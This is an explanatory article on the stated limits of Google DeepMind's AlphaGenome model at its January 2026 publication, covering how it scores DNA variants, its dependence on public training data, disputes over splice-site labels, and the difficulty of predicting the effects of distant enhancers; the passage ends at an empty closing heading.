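# The stated limits of AlphaGenome at its publication in January 2026

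## What AlphaGenome predicts and how it scores a mutation

AlphaGenome is Google DeepMind's AI model for predicting how changes in DNA affect gene regulation. Given a DNA sequence, it predicts what a range of laboratory experiments would measure there, such as how much RNA a cell makes from each gene. To estimate what a mutation does, researchers run the model on the sequence with and without the mutation and take the difference between the predictions. By the time the model appeared in *Nature* in January 2026, its makers and outside scientists had named several things it could not do, or could not yet do well. Many of these limits follow directly from how the model works.

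### Genes and the DNA around them

The human genome is about three billion base pairs long. A base pair is one unit of the DNA sequence, written as A, C, G or T. About 2% of the genome codes for proteins. The other 98%, called non-coding DNA, contains the sequences that control when a gene switches on and in which cells. Scientists long dismissed non-coding DNA as junk, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AlphaGenome Aims to Decode DNA’s ‘Dark Matter’*.

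A cell uses a gene by copying it into RNA. Gene expression is the amount of RNA the cell makes from that gene, and it accounts for much of the difference between a nerve cell and a muscle cell, which carry the same DNA. Before using the RNA to make a protein, the cell usually splices it, cutting out some segments (introns) and joining the rest (exons). By skipping different segments, cells can make many proteins from a single gene. Splicing errors can also cause disease. *AlphaGenome*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the model (Avsec and Latysheva, 2025), gives spinal muscular atrophy and some forms of cystic fibrosis as examples.

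Expression depends heavily on enhancers, stretches of DNA that raise the activity of a gene. Zimmer (2026) reports in The New York Times that such control sites can be thousands or even millions of letters from the genes they act on. The DNA between an enhancer and its gene can bend into a loop, bringing the two close together. Proteins called transcription factors attach to short, specific patterns of letters within the enhancer. The DNA also has to be accessible, and much of it is not because it is tightly coiled around proteins called histones. The open parts differ from one cell type to another.

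A variant is a difference, often of a single letter, between a DNA sequence and the reference genome, the standard human or mouse sequence with which geneticists compare others. In a protein-coding stretch, geneticists can use the genetic code to tell which building block of the protein a changed letter will alter. Non-coding DNA has no such code. A changed letter there might destroy or create a binding site, but very often it has no effect. Laboratories cannot test every single-letter change, because three alternative letters at each of three billion positions make about nine billion changes.

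Sequence-to-function models can replace some of that laboratory work. They learn from existing experiments to predict laboratory measurements from DNA sequence alone. Sun, Mews and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating sequence-to-function deep learning models for ancestry-stratified regulatory variant effect prediction*, place AlphaGenome after two earlier models: Enformer, also from Google DeepMind, and Borzoi, which predicts RNA levels along the genome. Those models had to trade sequence length against detail in their predictions. AlphaGenome's main technical advance was to combine a very long input with predictions at the level of single DNA letters.

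### One million letters in, thousands of tracks out

The model accepts up to 1,048,576 letters of DNA at once (2 to the power of 20, usually rounded to one million) and a setting for human or mouse. The maximum length is about one three-thousandth of the human genome, but long enough to hold a gene and many of the enhancers around it. Each letter enters as four numbers, one each for A, C, G and T, with a 1 for the letter present and a 0 for the other three. The model receives no other input, such as measurements from a patient or a living cell.

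AlphaGenome predicts a set of tracks, each of which is a signal along the genome for one type of experiment in one tissue or cell type. One track is DNA accessibility in natural killer cells, a kind of immune cell, and another is RNA in a sample of skin. The model produces 5,930 tracks for human DNA or 1,128 for mouse DNA, according to the journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Genomics* (2026). The tracks fall into 11 types, which Google DeepMind lists in the model's technical summary.

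| Output type | What it shows |
|---|---|
| RNA-seq | How much RNA comes from each position |
| CAGE | Where RNA copies of a gene begin |
| PRO-cap | Where RNA begins, caught while the cell is still making it |
| DNase-seq | Which DNA is accessible, tested with a DNA-cutting enzyme |
| ATAC-seq | Which DNA is accessible, tested with a different enzyme |
| Histone modifications | Chemical marks on histones, some of them typical of active enhancers |
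| Transcription factor binding | Where particular transcription factors attach |
| Contact maps | Which distant stretches of DNA lie close together in the cell |
| Splice sites | Where the cell can cut RNA |
| Splice site usage | How often it cuts there |
| Splice junctions | Which cut ends it joins, and how strongly |

For most of these types, the model gives a value for every letter, as Google DeepMind's *Exploring the genome with AlphaGenome* explains. Contact maps are coarser, and Google DeepMind tested them at a resolution of 4,000 letters. In an RNA track, the value at each letter is its coverage, roughly the number of RNA fragments in an experiment that include that letter. High coverage over a gene's exons means the cell makes a lot of RNA from that gene.

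AlphaGenome predicts a fixed list of tracks. In *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states*, the preprint on the model's successor, Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues describe the first version as limited to a catalogue of tracks that laboratories had already measured. A researcher whose cell type is missing from the catalogue has to use the most similar one in it.

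The model's first layers are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a set of small pattern detectors along the DNA sequence, and each detector gives a high value wherever the letters resemble the pattern it acquired in training. A detector might respond to the binding site of a particular transcription factor, or to the letters that typically mark the edge of an exon. Later convolutional layers combine small patterns into larger ones and shorten the sequence until each remaining position summarises a short stretch of DNA.

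Transformers then work on the shortened sequence. In a transformer, every position can draw on information from every other position, however distant, and training determines how much weight each connection gets. This allows an enhancer to affect the prediction for a gene tens of thousands of letters away. Next, a decoder expands the sequence back to its full length, and a separate set of final layers for each type of experiment turns the result into tracks.

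Google DeepMind trained the model in two stages, using experimental results mapped to the human and mouse reference genomes. In the first stage, models learned to reproduce the measured tracks. In the second, called distillation, a single "student" model learned to reproduce the predictions of the first-stage models, so that users can run one model instead of averaging several. The student fits on one high-end graphics processor and scores a variant across all its tracks in about a second.

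### From two predictions to a score

AlphaGenome predicts tracks and scores a variant indirectly, as the difference between its predictions for the changed and the unchanged sequence.

The model predicts the tracks for the reference sequence around the variant, then predicts them again for the same sequence with only the variant letter changed. A variant that adds or removes letters makes the two sequences different lengths, so the software has to line them up before comparing them. For inserted letters, the software takes the highest predicted value across the insertion, and for deleted letters it enters zero.

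There are now two versions of several thousand tracks, many of them a million values long. Most of those values are irrelevant, so the software keeps only part of each track. According to Google DeepMind's *How variant scoring works*, which now covers AlphaGenome 2, it keeps 501 letters centred on the variant for accessibility, 2,001 for most histone marks, and a gene's exons for expression, wherever they lie in the million letters. An expression score can therefore reflect a variant's effect on a distant gene, while an accessibility score reflects only effects close to the variant.

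The last step reduces what is left of each track to one number per sequence and compares the two numbers. For gene expression the formula is:

score = log(mean changed coverage + 0.001) − log(mean reference coverage + 0.001)

Both means are taken over the predicted RNA coverage in the gene's exons, and the logarithms are natural. Google DeepMind's software reference, *alphagenome.models.variant_scorers.GeneMaskLFCScorer*, describes the same comparison, a "log fold change" over exons.

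For example, an invented gene has exons that add up to 2,000 letters. In liver, the predicted coverage over those letters sums to 20,000 for the reference sequence, a mean of 10, and to 16,000 for the changed sequence, a mean of 8. The score is log(8.001) − log(10.001), or about −0.223. The minus sign means that the model predicts less RNA with the variant, and reversing the logarithm shows that predicted expression falls to about 80% of the reference level. A more highly expressed gene whose mean coverage fell from 100 to 80 would get practically the same score, because the formula measures proportional change.

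The 0.001 is there because zero has no logarithm, and many genes produce no RNA in some tissues. It makes no practical difference at a mean of 10, but it can change the score considerably in a nearly silent gene. A rise in mean coverage from 0 to 0.05 gives a score of about 3.93, far larger than in the liver example, although the gene still makes hardly any RNA. Google DeepMind also supplies separate scores for signal strength, which help users spot such cases.

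Other types of track have their own formulas. The accessibility score uses logarithms to base 2, so a doubling of the signal gives a score of about 1. The splice-site score is the size of the largest change in a site's probability anywhere in the gene, so a drop from 0.9 to 0.2 and a rise from 0.2 to 0.9 both score 0.7.

The first version of AlphaGenome can score a variant in every tissue and cell type at once. The sample table in Google DeepMind's *Batch variant scoring* has more than 120,000 rows, with a separate row for each combination of variant and track and, for expression, each gene. In one row, a single-letter change on chromosome 3 has a score of about −0.009 for accessibility in natural killer cells, which is close to no change.

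### The TAL1 leukaemia mutations

Google DeepMind's main example of the method is a set of mutations in T-cell acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, a cancer of the blood and bone marrow. The gene TAL1 helps immune cells mature and then shuts off. In many patients with this leukaemia, it is active when it should be off, and the cells can multiply out of control. Marc Mansour, a haematologist at University College London, spent years tracking down mutations that have this effect. The mutations lie in non-coding DNA about 8,000 letters from TAL1, and most insert a few letters at one site. The extra letters create a binding site for the transcription factor MYB, and the site becomes part of a powerful new enhancer that switches the gene on.

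AlphaGenome reproduced this mechanism from the sequence. JBrowse's *AlphaGenome predictions* works through one of the mutations, a 12-letter insertion from Jurkat, a laboratory line of leukaemia cells. With the insertion, the model predicts higher accessibility at the insertion itself, more of a histone mark typical of active enhancers around it, and more RNA from the exons of TAL1. The fixed catalogue has no exact match for the blood-forming cells that Mansour's team had studied, so the developers of JBrowse, a program for viewing genomes, chose the closest available, a type of immature blood cell.

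An expression score alone would have given only the last of those results. The accessibility and histone tracks add a plausible explanation of how the mutation acts, which a biologist can then check. Google DeepMind's *Example analysis workflow* also compares the known leukaemia mutations with a set of background variants as a control. If the model predicted more TAL1 activity for any change near the gene, its predictions for the leukaemia mutations would explain very little.

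Mansour told Zimmer that the result was "quite mind-blowing", but that his group still needed to go to the laboratory. His team had published the mechanism in 2014, so the model reproduced a known answer. The case also suits the model, because one small insertion has a large effect over a distance that is short relative to the model's million-letter input. Avsec and Latysheva thought AlphaGenome especially suitable for rare variants with potentially large effects.

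### Release dates and the first list of limits

Google DeepMind announced AlphaGenome on 25 June 2025, with a preprint and a preview version that researchers could query online for non-commercial work. More than 3,000 scientists had used it by 28 January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind open-sources AlphaGenome medical research model* (2026). That day, *Nature* published the paper, in which AlphaGenome matched or beat the best existing models in 25 of 26 tests of variant effects. The company also released the model for researchers to download. On 8 September it released *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026), a collection of ready-made predictions for every possible single-letter change in the human genome. On 11 November, Gayoso, Latysheva and colleagues introduced a successor in *AlphaGenome 2* (2026) that predicts how variants affect particular human cell types.

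Google DeepMind described AlphaGenome's limits in its June 2025 announcement, under the heading "Current limitations". When the *Nature* paper came out in January 2026, the company added a note about the publication to that announcement and kept the limitations text. The technical summary for the released model repeats that text word for word.

AlphaGenome still had difficulty capturing the influence of regulatory elements more than 100,000 letters away, and its ability to capture patterns specific to cells and tissues needed further work. The company had not designed or validated it for personal genome prediction, which means predicting an individual's molecular measurements from their full sequence. Its molecular predictions also do not fully explain how variants lead to complex traits or diseases. In its announcement, the company restricts the predictions to research and rules out direct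 clinical use.

In press coverage from January 2026, Steven Salzberg, a computational biologist at Johns Hopkins University, told Zimmer that the model's makers put too much trust in their training data. Scientific American's *Google DeepMind unleashes new AI to investigate DNA’s ‘dark matter’*, published the same month, reported that the model covers only humans and mice and can miss real effects of a variant. It added that the company was working on better ways to report how uncertain the model's predictions are.

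## Dependence on public training data

The training data that Salzberg distrusts came from large public research projects. Google DeepMind names four of them:

- ENCODE, the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements, records which DNA is accessible, where transcription factors attach and which genes are active in different cell types. It has catalogued more than a million regulatory elements.
- GTEx, the Genotype-Tissue Expression project, measures RNA in tissues from human donors to find out which of the donors' variants affect gene expression.
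- 4D Nucleome maps how DNA folds inside the cell nucleus, and so which distant stretches lie close together.
- FANTOM5 records where cells start copying DNA into RNA.

ENCODE and GTEx were the main sources of AlphaGenome's training data, according to the Broad Institute's *How massive datasets generated at Broad are powering the latest AI models*, an interview with a leader of each project. Both projects began long before AlphaGenome and aimed to find out what non-coding DNA does. Kristin Ardlie, the director of GTEx, said they now support work that their builders could not have considered.

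Google DeepMind released its training data along with the model, but left out the GTEx tissue data because of licensing restrictions. Anyone who wants to repeat the training has to obtain that data separately.

### How measurement errors get into the predictions

During training, the model predicts the tracks for a stretch of reference DNA, and the training software compares them with the measured tracks. The software then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to shrink the difference, and repeats the process across the genome. The target is always the measurement, which can differ from what happens in the cell:

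measured value = true value + systematic error + random error

Random errors are unrelated to the DNA sequence, so they tend to cancel out over many similar sequences, but systematic errors do not. For example, the enzyme in a DNase-seq experiment cuts some patterns of letters more readily than others, which makes those patterns look more accessible than they are. Because these patterns are in the sequence, the model can match its training data more closely by reproducing the error. With enough data, its predictions approach the true value plus the systematic error.

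Google DeepMind tested the model's predicted tracks on stretches of DNA held back from training, but the measurements there came from the same types of experiment as the training data. If an error affects both sets of measurements, a prediction that repeats it counts as correct, and more data of the same kind will not expose it.

Cai, Kleist and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Biologists*, describe biological data as indirect measurements that depend on the technology and the design of the experiment. Datasets contain only what current methods can measure and what researchers have chosen to study, so models trained on them have the same uneven coverage of species, tissues and types of experiment.

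Scientists have raised four problems with the training data for models like AlphaGenome. There is too little of it, laboratories have not standardised it, some of its labels are wrong or disputed, and the DNA in it hardly varies. These problems need different remedies. For instance, repeating the same experiments on more samples would reduce random error but would not correct a mislabelled splice site.

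### Too little data and too few standards

Ben Lehner, head of generative and synthetic genomics at the Wellcome Sanger Institute, argued in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to paper on Google DeepMind’s AlphaGenome* that AI models are only as good as their training data. He said that most existing biological datasets are too small and not well standardised, and that the most important challenge is to generate better data quickly and cheaply and to keep both the data and the resulting models open to everyone.

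AlphaGenome's data amount to trillions of numbers, from thousands of tracks along a genome of three billion letters. But measurements of the same DNA with something changed are scarce. Brad Bernstein, a leader of ENCODE, told the Broad Institute that researchers have a lot of data on where transcription factors bind and which genes are on in which cell type, but not massive amounts of data from human cells on variations and perturbations, meaning changes to the DNA or to the cell's condition.

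Xianghua Li, a lecturer in medical and molecular genetics at King's College London, told the Science Media Centre that the effects of very rare variants remain hard to predict and that there is not enough good data on them. Researchers usually measure a variant's effect in people by comparing carriers with non-carriers, but if one person in 10,000 has the variant, a study of 1,000 donors has about a 90% chance of including no carriers. Gayoso and colleagues add that even in large studies of this kind, it is hard to separate the variant responsible for an effect from others that people tend to inherit with it.

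This shortage affects AlphaGenome's testing more than its training. The model can score a rare variant as easily as a common one because scoring doesn't require data from carriers. But researchers can check the score only if someone has measured the variant's effect.

Poor standardisation is a separate problem, because laboratories can differ in how they store tissue, how much RNA they sequence and how they process the results. If one laboratory measures liver and another measures kidney, a difference in method will look like a difference between the organs, and a model trained on both datasets will learn it as a biological difference.

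Processing alone can change a result considerably. To count the RNA from each gene, researchers need an annotation, a list of where genes and their exons lie. *Genome annotations matter* cites a comparison in which only about 16% of genes had identical counts under three widely used annotations. This is a strict test, since counts that differ by a single RNA fragment are not identical. AlphaGenome avoids part of this problem because it trains on coverage at each position rather than on counts per gene. The choice of annotation still matters for expression scores, which depend on where a gene's exons are listed.

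Lehner has some research funding from Google DeepMind and a small collaboration with the company, but he did not help develop AlphaGenome. He also leads work to produce large biological datasets for AI, so his argument favours his own field. Bernstein is in a similar position, as he helped build ENCODE and his team has collaborated with Google scientists on another model of gene regulation. Li did not reply to the Science Media Centre's request for a declaration of interests.

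### Two genomes

The DNA used to train AlphaGenome lacks variety. Adam Kosiorek, one of the model's developers, wrote in the abstract of a keynote talk that it trains on "just two i.i.d. examples", the human and mouse reference genomes. Statisticians generally want examples to be "independent and identically distributed" (i.i.d.), meaning that each is a separate draw from the same source, as when a pollster picks people at random.

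By that standard the human genome is a single example. It divides into about 2,900 stretches of the model's maximum length, but these share one evolutionary history and contain many related sequences. The model therefore has to learn the effect of a letter by comparing different places in the genome. Thousands of sites resemble the binding pattern of a given transcription factor, and some differ from it by one letter. If those sites show less binding, the model can learn that the letter matters.

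The effect of a single DNA letter is hard to isolate by comparing different sites in a genome, because two sites that differ at that letter usually also differ at many letters around it and lie near different genes. A laboratory experiment can change one letter and leave everything else alone. AlphaGenome's training on the reference genomes includes no pairs of sequences that differ by only one letter, even though researchers use the model mainly to predict the effects of such changes.

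GTEx tissue came from many people with different DNA, but the training matches the measurements to the reference sequence. Where a donor's DNA differed from the reference, the model received the reference letter, so GTEx doesn't supply the missing variety.

According to its technical summary, Google DeepMind extended each million-letter training stretch by 2,048 letters on either side so that the software could shift the window during training. This stops the model from relying on exact positions, but it adds no new sequence.

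Kosiorek called it remarkable that training on two examples works at all, and credited the assumptions built into the model. One such assumption is that a short pattern of letters means much the same wherever it occurs, so the first layers slide the same pattern detectors along the whole sequence. The TAL1 result is evidence that this can work, since the model predicted the effect of inserted letters that are not in the reference genome. Because the training data are narrow, it is still uncertain how well the model handles sequences less like the reference. Google DeepMind's *FAQs* warn that the company has not benchmarked predictions for other species or synthetic DNA.

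### Salzberg's objection to the splice-site labels

Salzberg uses splicing to make an argument about labels. No simple pattern in the DNA marks the borders between exons and introns. Most introns begin with GT and end with AG, but each pair also occurs by chance about once every 16 letters. Scientists have therefore spent decades compiling catalogues of splice sites from experiments.

The catalogues differ because scientists disagree about which sites are real. Salzberg told The New York Times that after 25 years of work, the field still has no "agreed-upon gold-standard set". On this argument, a model trained on such catalogues learns their mistakes along with their correct entries. Salzberg said of AI programs of this kind, "I see no value in them at all right now."

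In 2018, *Open questions* described hundreds of disagreements between the two dominant lists of protein-coding genes, RefSeq and Ensembl/GENCODE. Salzberg's group built a third catalogue, CHESS, from GTEx measurements of 54 body sites in hundreds of people. According to *CHESS 3*, the filtering for the catalogue's current version removed millions of RNA fragments as noise. Salzberg therefore has direct experience of the problem, but also a stake in how scientists judge the rival lists.

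Minkin and Salzberg (2025), in *Conservation assessment of human splice site annotation based on a 470-genome alignment*, tried to measure how many catalogued splice sites are doubtful. Mutations that destroy an important splice site tend to die out, so other mammals should have the same DNA letters in the same place. They therefore compared human splice sites with the matching DNA of up to 404 other mammals. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish good sites from meaningless ones. The examples of good sites came from MANE, a list of one RNA version per protein-coding gene on which RefSeq and GENCODE agree, and the examples of meaningless sites were random positions inside introns. They then applied the classifier to the sites outside MANE.

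The classifier rated only 30% to 50% of those remaining sites in protein-coding genes as well supported, and at most 17% in long non-coding RNAs, which cells make but do not translate into protein. Human genetic variation was consistent with the ratings in protein-coding genes, where variants that break the GT or AG were two to six times less common at well-supported sites than at the other sites.

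Minkin and Salzberg give the gene HSPB1 as one example. Its MANE version produces a protein 205 amino acids long. GENCODE also lists a version with one different splice site, which would shorten the protein to 143. In the GTEx data, tens of RNA fragments support that splice, compared with hundreds of thousands or millions for the usual one. Minkin and Salzberg suspect that the rare splice is a technical artefact or a cellular mistake.

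Other findings in the same study limit this objection. MANE sites make up at least 75% of all splice sites in the protein-coding entries of every catalogue, and adding the well-supported sites from outside MANE brings the share to between 80% and 90%. A model trained on these catalogues would therefore get mostly sound examples for protein-coding genes. Some of the remaining sites may also be real, since a site that evolved recently in humans or other primates would fail a conservation test. The authors acknowledge that conservation was one of the criteria for choosing MANE, which could exaggerate the contrast.

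Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a real splice site. Cells make splicing mistakes, and RNA sequencing detects them. *Splicing accuracy varies across human introns, tissues, age and disease* examined splice junctions in GTEx data that were missing from a 2019 annotation. By 2021, annotators had accepted fewer than 1% of them on average, and the study concluded that over 98% of such junctions probably come from inaccurate splicing. Sequencing data can therefore accurately record a site where a cell occasionally cuts by mistake, but the site is mislabeled if "splice site" means a place where cutting produces a useful RNA.

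AlphaGenome's splice-site track needs a yes-or-no label at each position, so a mistaken catalogue entry harms it directly. The usage and junction tracks measure degree, so a rare mistake should get a low value. The tracks for accessibility, histone marks, transcription factors and contact maps do not depend on lists of splice sites. Those measurements have their own errors, but Salzberg's example is not evidence about them, so his verdict is much broader than his argument supports.

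It is also hard to reconcile with some of his own work. Salzberg co-authored *OpenSpliceAI* (Chao, Mao and colleagues, 2025), which presents a deep-learning program that predicts splice sites from DNA. Its abstract calls SpliceAI, the earlier model it rebuilds, "one of the most accurate methods" for finding splicing signals in DNA. He could find such a program useful and still doubt a much broader model of gene regulation, but he would need a reason beyond the imperfect catalogues.

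### Whether new experiments answer him

Other scientists disagreed with Salzberg about AlphaGenome's value. Mark Gerstein, a computational biologist at Yale, told The New York Times that he would probably add it to his toolbox, and Mansour already uses it in his cancer research. The most relevant evidence came from Lehner, who told the Science Media Centre that the Sanger Institute had tested the model on more than half a million new experiments and that "it does indeed perform very well".

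The size of the test is impressive, and using new experiments avoids the risk that the answers were already in the training data. But Lehner gave no score and did not say what the experiments measured. The *Generative Genomics* programme at his institute, the Wellcome Sanger Institute, measures hundreds of thousands of protein, RNA and DNA variants in parallel, so an "experiment" probably means one variant in a very large batch. If the batch measured only DNA accessibility or gene activity, it would not test the model's predictions about splice sites.

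Robert Goldstone, head of genomics at the Francis Crick Institute in London, thought AlphaGenome did exceptionally well on tasks with rigid "grammatical" rules, such as splice-site prediction. He expected it to replace older standard tools for that task immediately. Goldstone declared no interests. Google DeepMind has a laboratory at the Crick, but he did not work on the model.

Google DeepMind's own results support the first half of that judgement better than the second. The company scored several of its splicing tests with a measure that reaches 1 when a model ranks every true case above every false one. AlphaGenome scored 0.79 at recognising splice sites in DNA held back from training, only 1% better than an existing tool, DeltaSplice. It scored 0.76 on variants statistically linked to splicing differences between people, about 14% better than another tool, Pangolin.

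MFASS is a laboratory assay that puts short gene segments into cells, with and without a variant, and measures whether the cells keep the exon. AlphaGenome scored 0.51 on it, about 6% worse than Pangolin, but matched or beat the best existing model on the other 25 variant tests. MFASS is one of the more informative tests of Salzberg's objection because its answers come from observed splicing rather than a catalogue. A held-out test of splice-site recognition is weaker evidence because its answers can contain the same labelling mistakes as the training data.

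A model trained on imperfect labels can still be useful, and success on independent experiments can show that it is. Suppose a tenth of the training labels are wrong, and the errors are unrelated to the sequence. The model will mostly learn the pattern shared by the correct labels, and its predictions can end up more accurate than the labels it was trained on. If the errors have a pattern of their own, the model will learn that too. Sites where cells often cut RNA by mistake could easily share a pattern, because they presumably resemble proper splice sites.

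Experiments on well-established exons would not reveal such an error. Researchers would have to test the disputed sites, for example by looking for the proteins that the extra RNA versions should produce. Minkin and Salzberg cite a protein study that predicted only one in six alternative versions is functional. Salzberg is right that nobody has settled which sites are real, and a good score from the Sanger Institute does not change that. But if the institute's detailed results bear out Lehner's summary, the score makes Salzberg's verdict of "no value" very hard to defend.

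### Experiments designed to produce training data

Several groups now produce the kind of data that Lehner and Bernstein find lacking. These groups generally make thousands of DNA sequences with chosen changes, put them into cells together, and use sequencing to measure what each one does. One laboratory can handle all the sequences in the same way, which helps standardise the data. The changes also provide variety that the reference genome does not have.

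For splicing, Koplik, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of 87,546 single and double variants in *Massively parallel assay of human splice variants reveals cis-regulatory drivers*. Double variants can show whether two changes together have an effect that neither has alone. In *Deep indel mutagenesis reveals the regulatory and modulatory architecture*, Lehner and colleagues (2025) inserted and deleted letters to map which parts of human exons control splicing, using a method they describe as very cheap. These experiments measure splicing directly, so their labels do not depend on a choice between RefSeq and GENCODE.

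Over five years, another group built more than 64,000 synthetic enhancers and measured their activity in laboratory models of blood formation, as Lab Manager reports. The researchers used healthy cells instead of the cancer cell lines common in such work, because healthy cells represent human biology better. The data went into an AI model.

The Atlas of Variant Effects Alliance, an international collaboration founded in 2020, plans to build a comprehensive atlas of variant effects in key regions of human and pathogen genomes (*AVE Annual Report 2025*, 2026). It also runs workshops and maintains shared resources, including a database of results.

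Assays that use short pieces of DNA test them away from their normal place in the genome, as Gayoso and colleagues point out, so the assays miss the influence of the surrounding DNA and its packaging. Editing the genome in place avoids this, but researchers can do it only at a limited number of sites and in cell types that are easy to work with. Bernstein would like to see experiments that mutate the whole genome in one cell type after another. He told the Broad Institute that the amount of data needed for a model to fully capture long-range regulation "kind of boggles the mind".

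AlphaGenome 2 still has this problem. Its developers added many more measurements, mainly from single cells, but the DNA still came from the human and mouse reference genomes. In one training stage, the model also received randomly mutated sequences. No laboratory had measured these sequences, so their target values were predictions from earlier AlphaGenome 2 models.

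## Regulation from more than 100,000 letters away

AlphaGenome accepts about a million letters of DNA at once, but Avsec and Latysheva list regulatory elements more than 100,000 letters from a gene among its remaining difficulties. The model's effective reach can be shorter than its input. Effective reach is the distance over which a change in the DNA alters the prediction about as much as it alters the real gene's activity. It depends on what the model learns in training, whereas the designers choose the input length.

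### Why a long input does not guarantee a long reach

AlphaGenome's input is about a million letters long. An enhancer farther than that from its gene cannot be in the same input, so a mutation in the enhancer cannot change the prediction for that gene. With the gene in the middle, the input covers about 524,000 letters on either side, but researchers can shift it to cover more DNA on one side.

*Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (Nagai, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's receptive field as the span of input positions that influence a prediction. AlphaGenome's transformers allow the whole input to contribute in principle, but training strengthens a connection only if that reduces the error on the measured tracks. If the DNA close to a gene is enough to predict its RNA fairly well, learning what distant DNA does reduces the error only slightly. A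 letter 300,000 positions away can then be connected to the prediction and have almost no effect on it.

Researchers can measure a model's effective reach by removing or scrambling distant DNA and checking how much the prediction changes. *The Dark Regulome* (2026) applied this approach to 30,448 non-coding elements, using genomic foundation models, which learn from DNA sequences without laboratory measurements. Removing elements within 10,000 letters of a gene's start had an average effect of about 0.21 on the study's scale, compared with less than 0.001 for elements farther away. These numbers do not apply to AlphaGenome, which trains on measurements of gene activity, but they show how abruptly influence can fall with distance.

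### How a distant enhancer acts on a gene

An enhancer usually acts by physically touching a gene's promoter, the stretch of DNA where the cell starts copying the gene into RNA. *Central Dogma Transformer* (2026) summarises the standard account, in which a protein called CTCF binds to particular DNA sites and helps hold in place the loops that bring enhancer and promoter together.

A loop can bypass nearer genes. *Large-scale discovery of neural enhancers for cis-regulation therapies* describes three enhancers that lie 392,000, 599,000 and 622,000 letters beyond the gene GNAS. When researchers activated them with a CRISPR-based tool, GNAS became more active, although several other genes lie between it and the enhancers. If GNAS were in the middle of AlphaGenome's input, the two farthest enhancers would be outside it.

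To predict such effects, a model has to infer from the sequence which distant stretches are active in a given cell type and which genes they contact. The important letters may lie outside the enhancer. *Central Dogma Transformer* gives the example of FNDC5, a gene with an experimentally confirmed distant enhancer. The model's prediction of the enhancer's effect was most sensitive to a CTCF site that was probably a loop anchor or a boundary around the region containing both the enhancer and the gene. This hypothesis comes from the model and still needs a laboratory test.

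Contact alone does not prove that one stretch of DNA controls another. In two human cell lines, *Extending Sequence Length is Not All You Need* (2026) found that about 99% of genes had contacts with DNA more than 50,000 letters away. The median gene had nearly 200,000 such contacts, far too many for all of them to affect its expression. The study also tested a model that takes laboratory measurements as input. The model's error rose by 4.7% without the contact data and by 22.3% without data on a histone mark typical of active enhancers.

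Estimates of how much regulation is distant vary. *An encyclopedia of human enhancer–gene regulatory interactions* used a model called ENCODE-rE2G to predict about 92 million links between enhancers and genes across 1,458 biological samples. About three quarters of the links spanned less than 100,000 letters, and the other quarter or so are in the range Google DeepMind calls difficult. A gene had about six predicted enhancers on average in each sample, so one or two of them would typically be that far away.

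The study that examined GNAS found a larger share of distant enhancers. Of 100 CRISPR guides that raised a gene's activity through an enhancer, 37 targeted DNA within 100,000 letters of the gene. However, that method forces enhancers on, so it shows what they can do rather than what they normally do. *Modeling nascent transcription from chromatin landscape and structure with CLASTER* argues that regulation is mostly local, and cites CRISPR studies in which non-coding variants mostly altered the nearest gene. In human T cells, *Genome-scale mapping of variant, enhancer and gene function* found that enhancers had weaker effects the farther they were from their genes. An accurate model should therefore give distant DNA less weight on average, but tests of AlphaGenome's predecessor, Enformer, found that it gave distant DNA far too little.

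### How Enformer underestimated distant enhancers

In 2023, a research group tested Enformer against two large surveys of gene expression and five sets of experiments in which scientists had changed or moved DNA. The group's lead author has since worked on both versions of AlphaGenome.

Enformer accepts about 196,000 letters, or 98,000 on either side of a gene. This range includes about 84% of high-confidence enhancer–gene pairs, compared with 47% for the earlier model Basenji2, according to *Personalized gene expression prediction in the era of deep learning*. In a typical human tissue, the correlation across genes between Enformer's predictions and measured expression was 0.79, where 1 would be a perfect match.

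To find the source of this accuracy, the group blanked out the outer parts of the input. With only 1,001 letters around the start of each gene, Enformer explained about two thirds as much of the variation in expression as it did with the full input. Widening the window to about 40,000 letters helped substantially. The outermost two thirds of the input added about 1% of the total, although that DNA contained about a quarter of the enhancers that experiments had confirmed.

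Enformer did much better with promoters than with enhancers. In one set of experiments, scientists had combined 1,000 promoter fragments with 1,000 enhancer fragments. Enformer's predictions correlated at 0.81 with the measured strength of the promoters, but only at 0.14 with that of the enhancers. This test was somewhat unfair, because the fragments were on small rings of DNA unlike anything in Enformer's training data.

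The group therefore turned to experiments on enhancers in their natural positions. These used CRISPR interference, which silences a chosen stretch of DNA without changing its letters. If silencing an enhancer lowers a gene's expression, the size of the drop shows how much the enhancer contributed. To imitate this in Enformer, the group shuffled 2,000 letters around each enhancer, ran the model again, and averaged the result over 25 shuffles.

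Silencing a confirmed enhancer changed expression by about 20% in the median experiment, but by only about 4% in Enformer's predictions. The predicted effect was roughly inversely proportional to distance, so an enhancer ten times as far away had about a tenth of the predicted effect. The measured effects did not follow this pattern.

The results were similar for eQTLs, which are variants statistically linked to the expression of a gene across many people. Enformer's average predicted effect was below 1% for eQTLs more than 1,000 letters from the start of the gene, while the measured effects showed no comparable decline. The measurements were on a normalised scale rather than in percentages, so the group could compare trends but not effect sizes.

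Some decline in an enhancer's effect with distance is realistic. The group moved confirmed enhancers to different positions in Enformer's input. The median predicted effect was 16% at 3,000 letters from the gene, 10% at 10,000 and about 1% at the edge of the input. A laboratory experiment that moved a real enhancer had found a broadly similar trend. But Enformer predicted much the same decline everywhere, whereas in cells some distant enhancers have strong effects and others have none.

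### Too many candidates far from the gene

The group suggested that Enformer underestimated distant enhancers because real ones are hard to find among the candidates. Stretches of DNA that resemble enhancers were about equally common at every distance up to 100,000 letters from a gene, but the enhancers that experiments had confirmed were mostly close to it. So the farther a candidate is from a gene, the less likely it is to affect that gene.

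An invented example shows how this can shrink the predictions. Suppose every real enhancer raises a gene's expression by 20%. Near the gene, half of the candidates are real, while far away only one in 50 is. If the model cannot tell which ones are real, it minimises its average squared error by giving each candidate the average effect for its distance:

predicted effect = share of candidates that are real × effect of a real enhancer

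This gives 10% near the gene and 0.4% far away. The prediction for a real distant enhancer is therefore 50 times too small, even though it is the best estimate possible from the information available to the model.

The group offered this as a hypothesis and suggested two possible causes of the problem. Enformer might fail to identify which distant enhancers are active in a particular cell type, in which case data from more cell types and species should help. Or it might fail to identify which genes those enhancers contact, in which case it would make sense to train a model on DNA contacts as well.

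### What AlphaGenome changed

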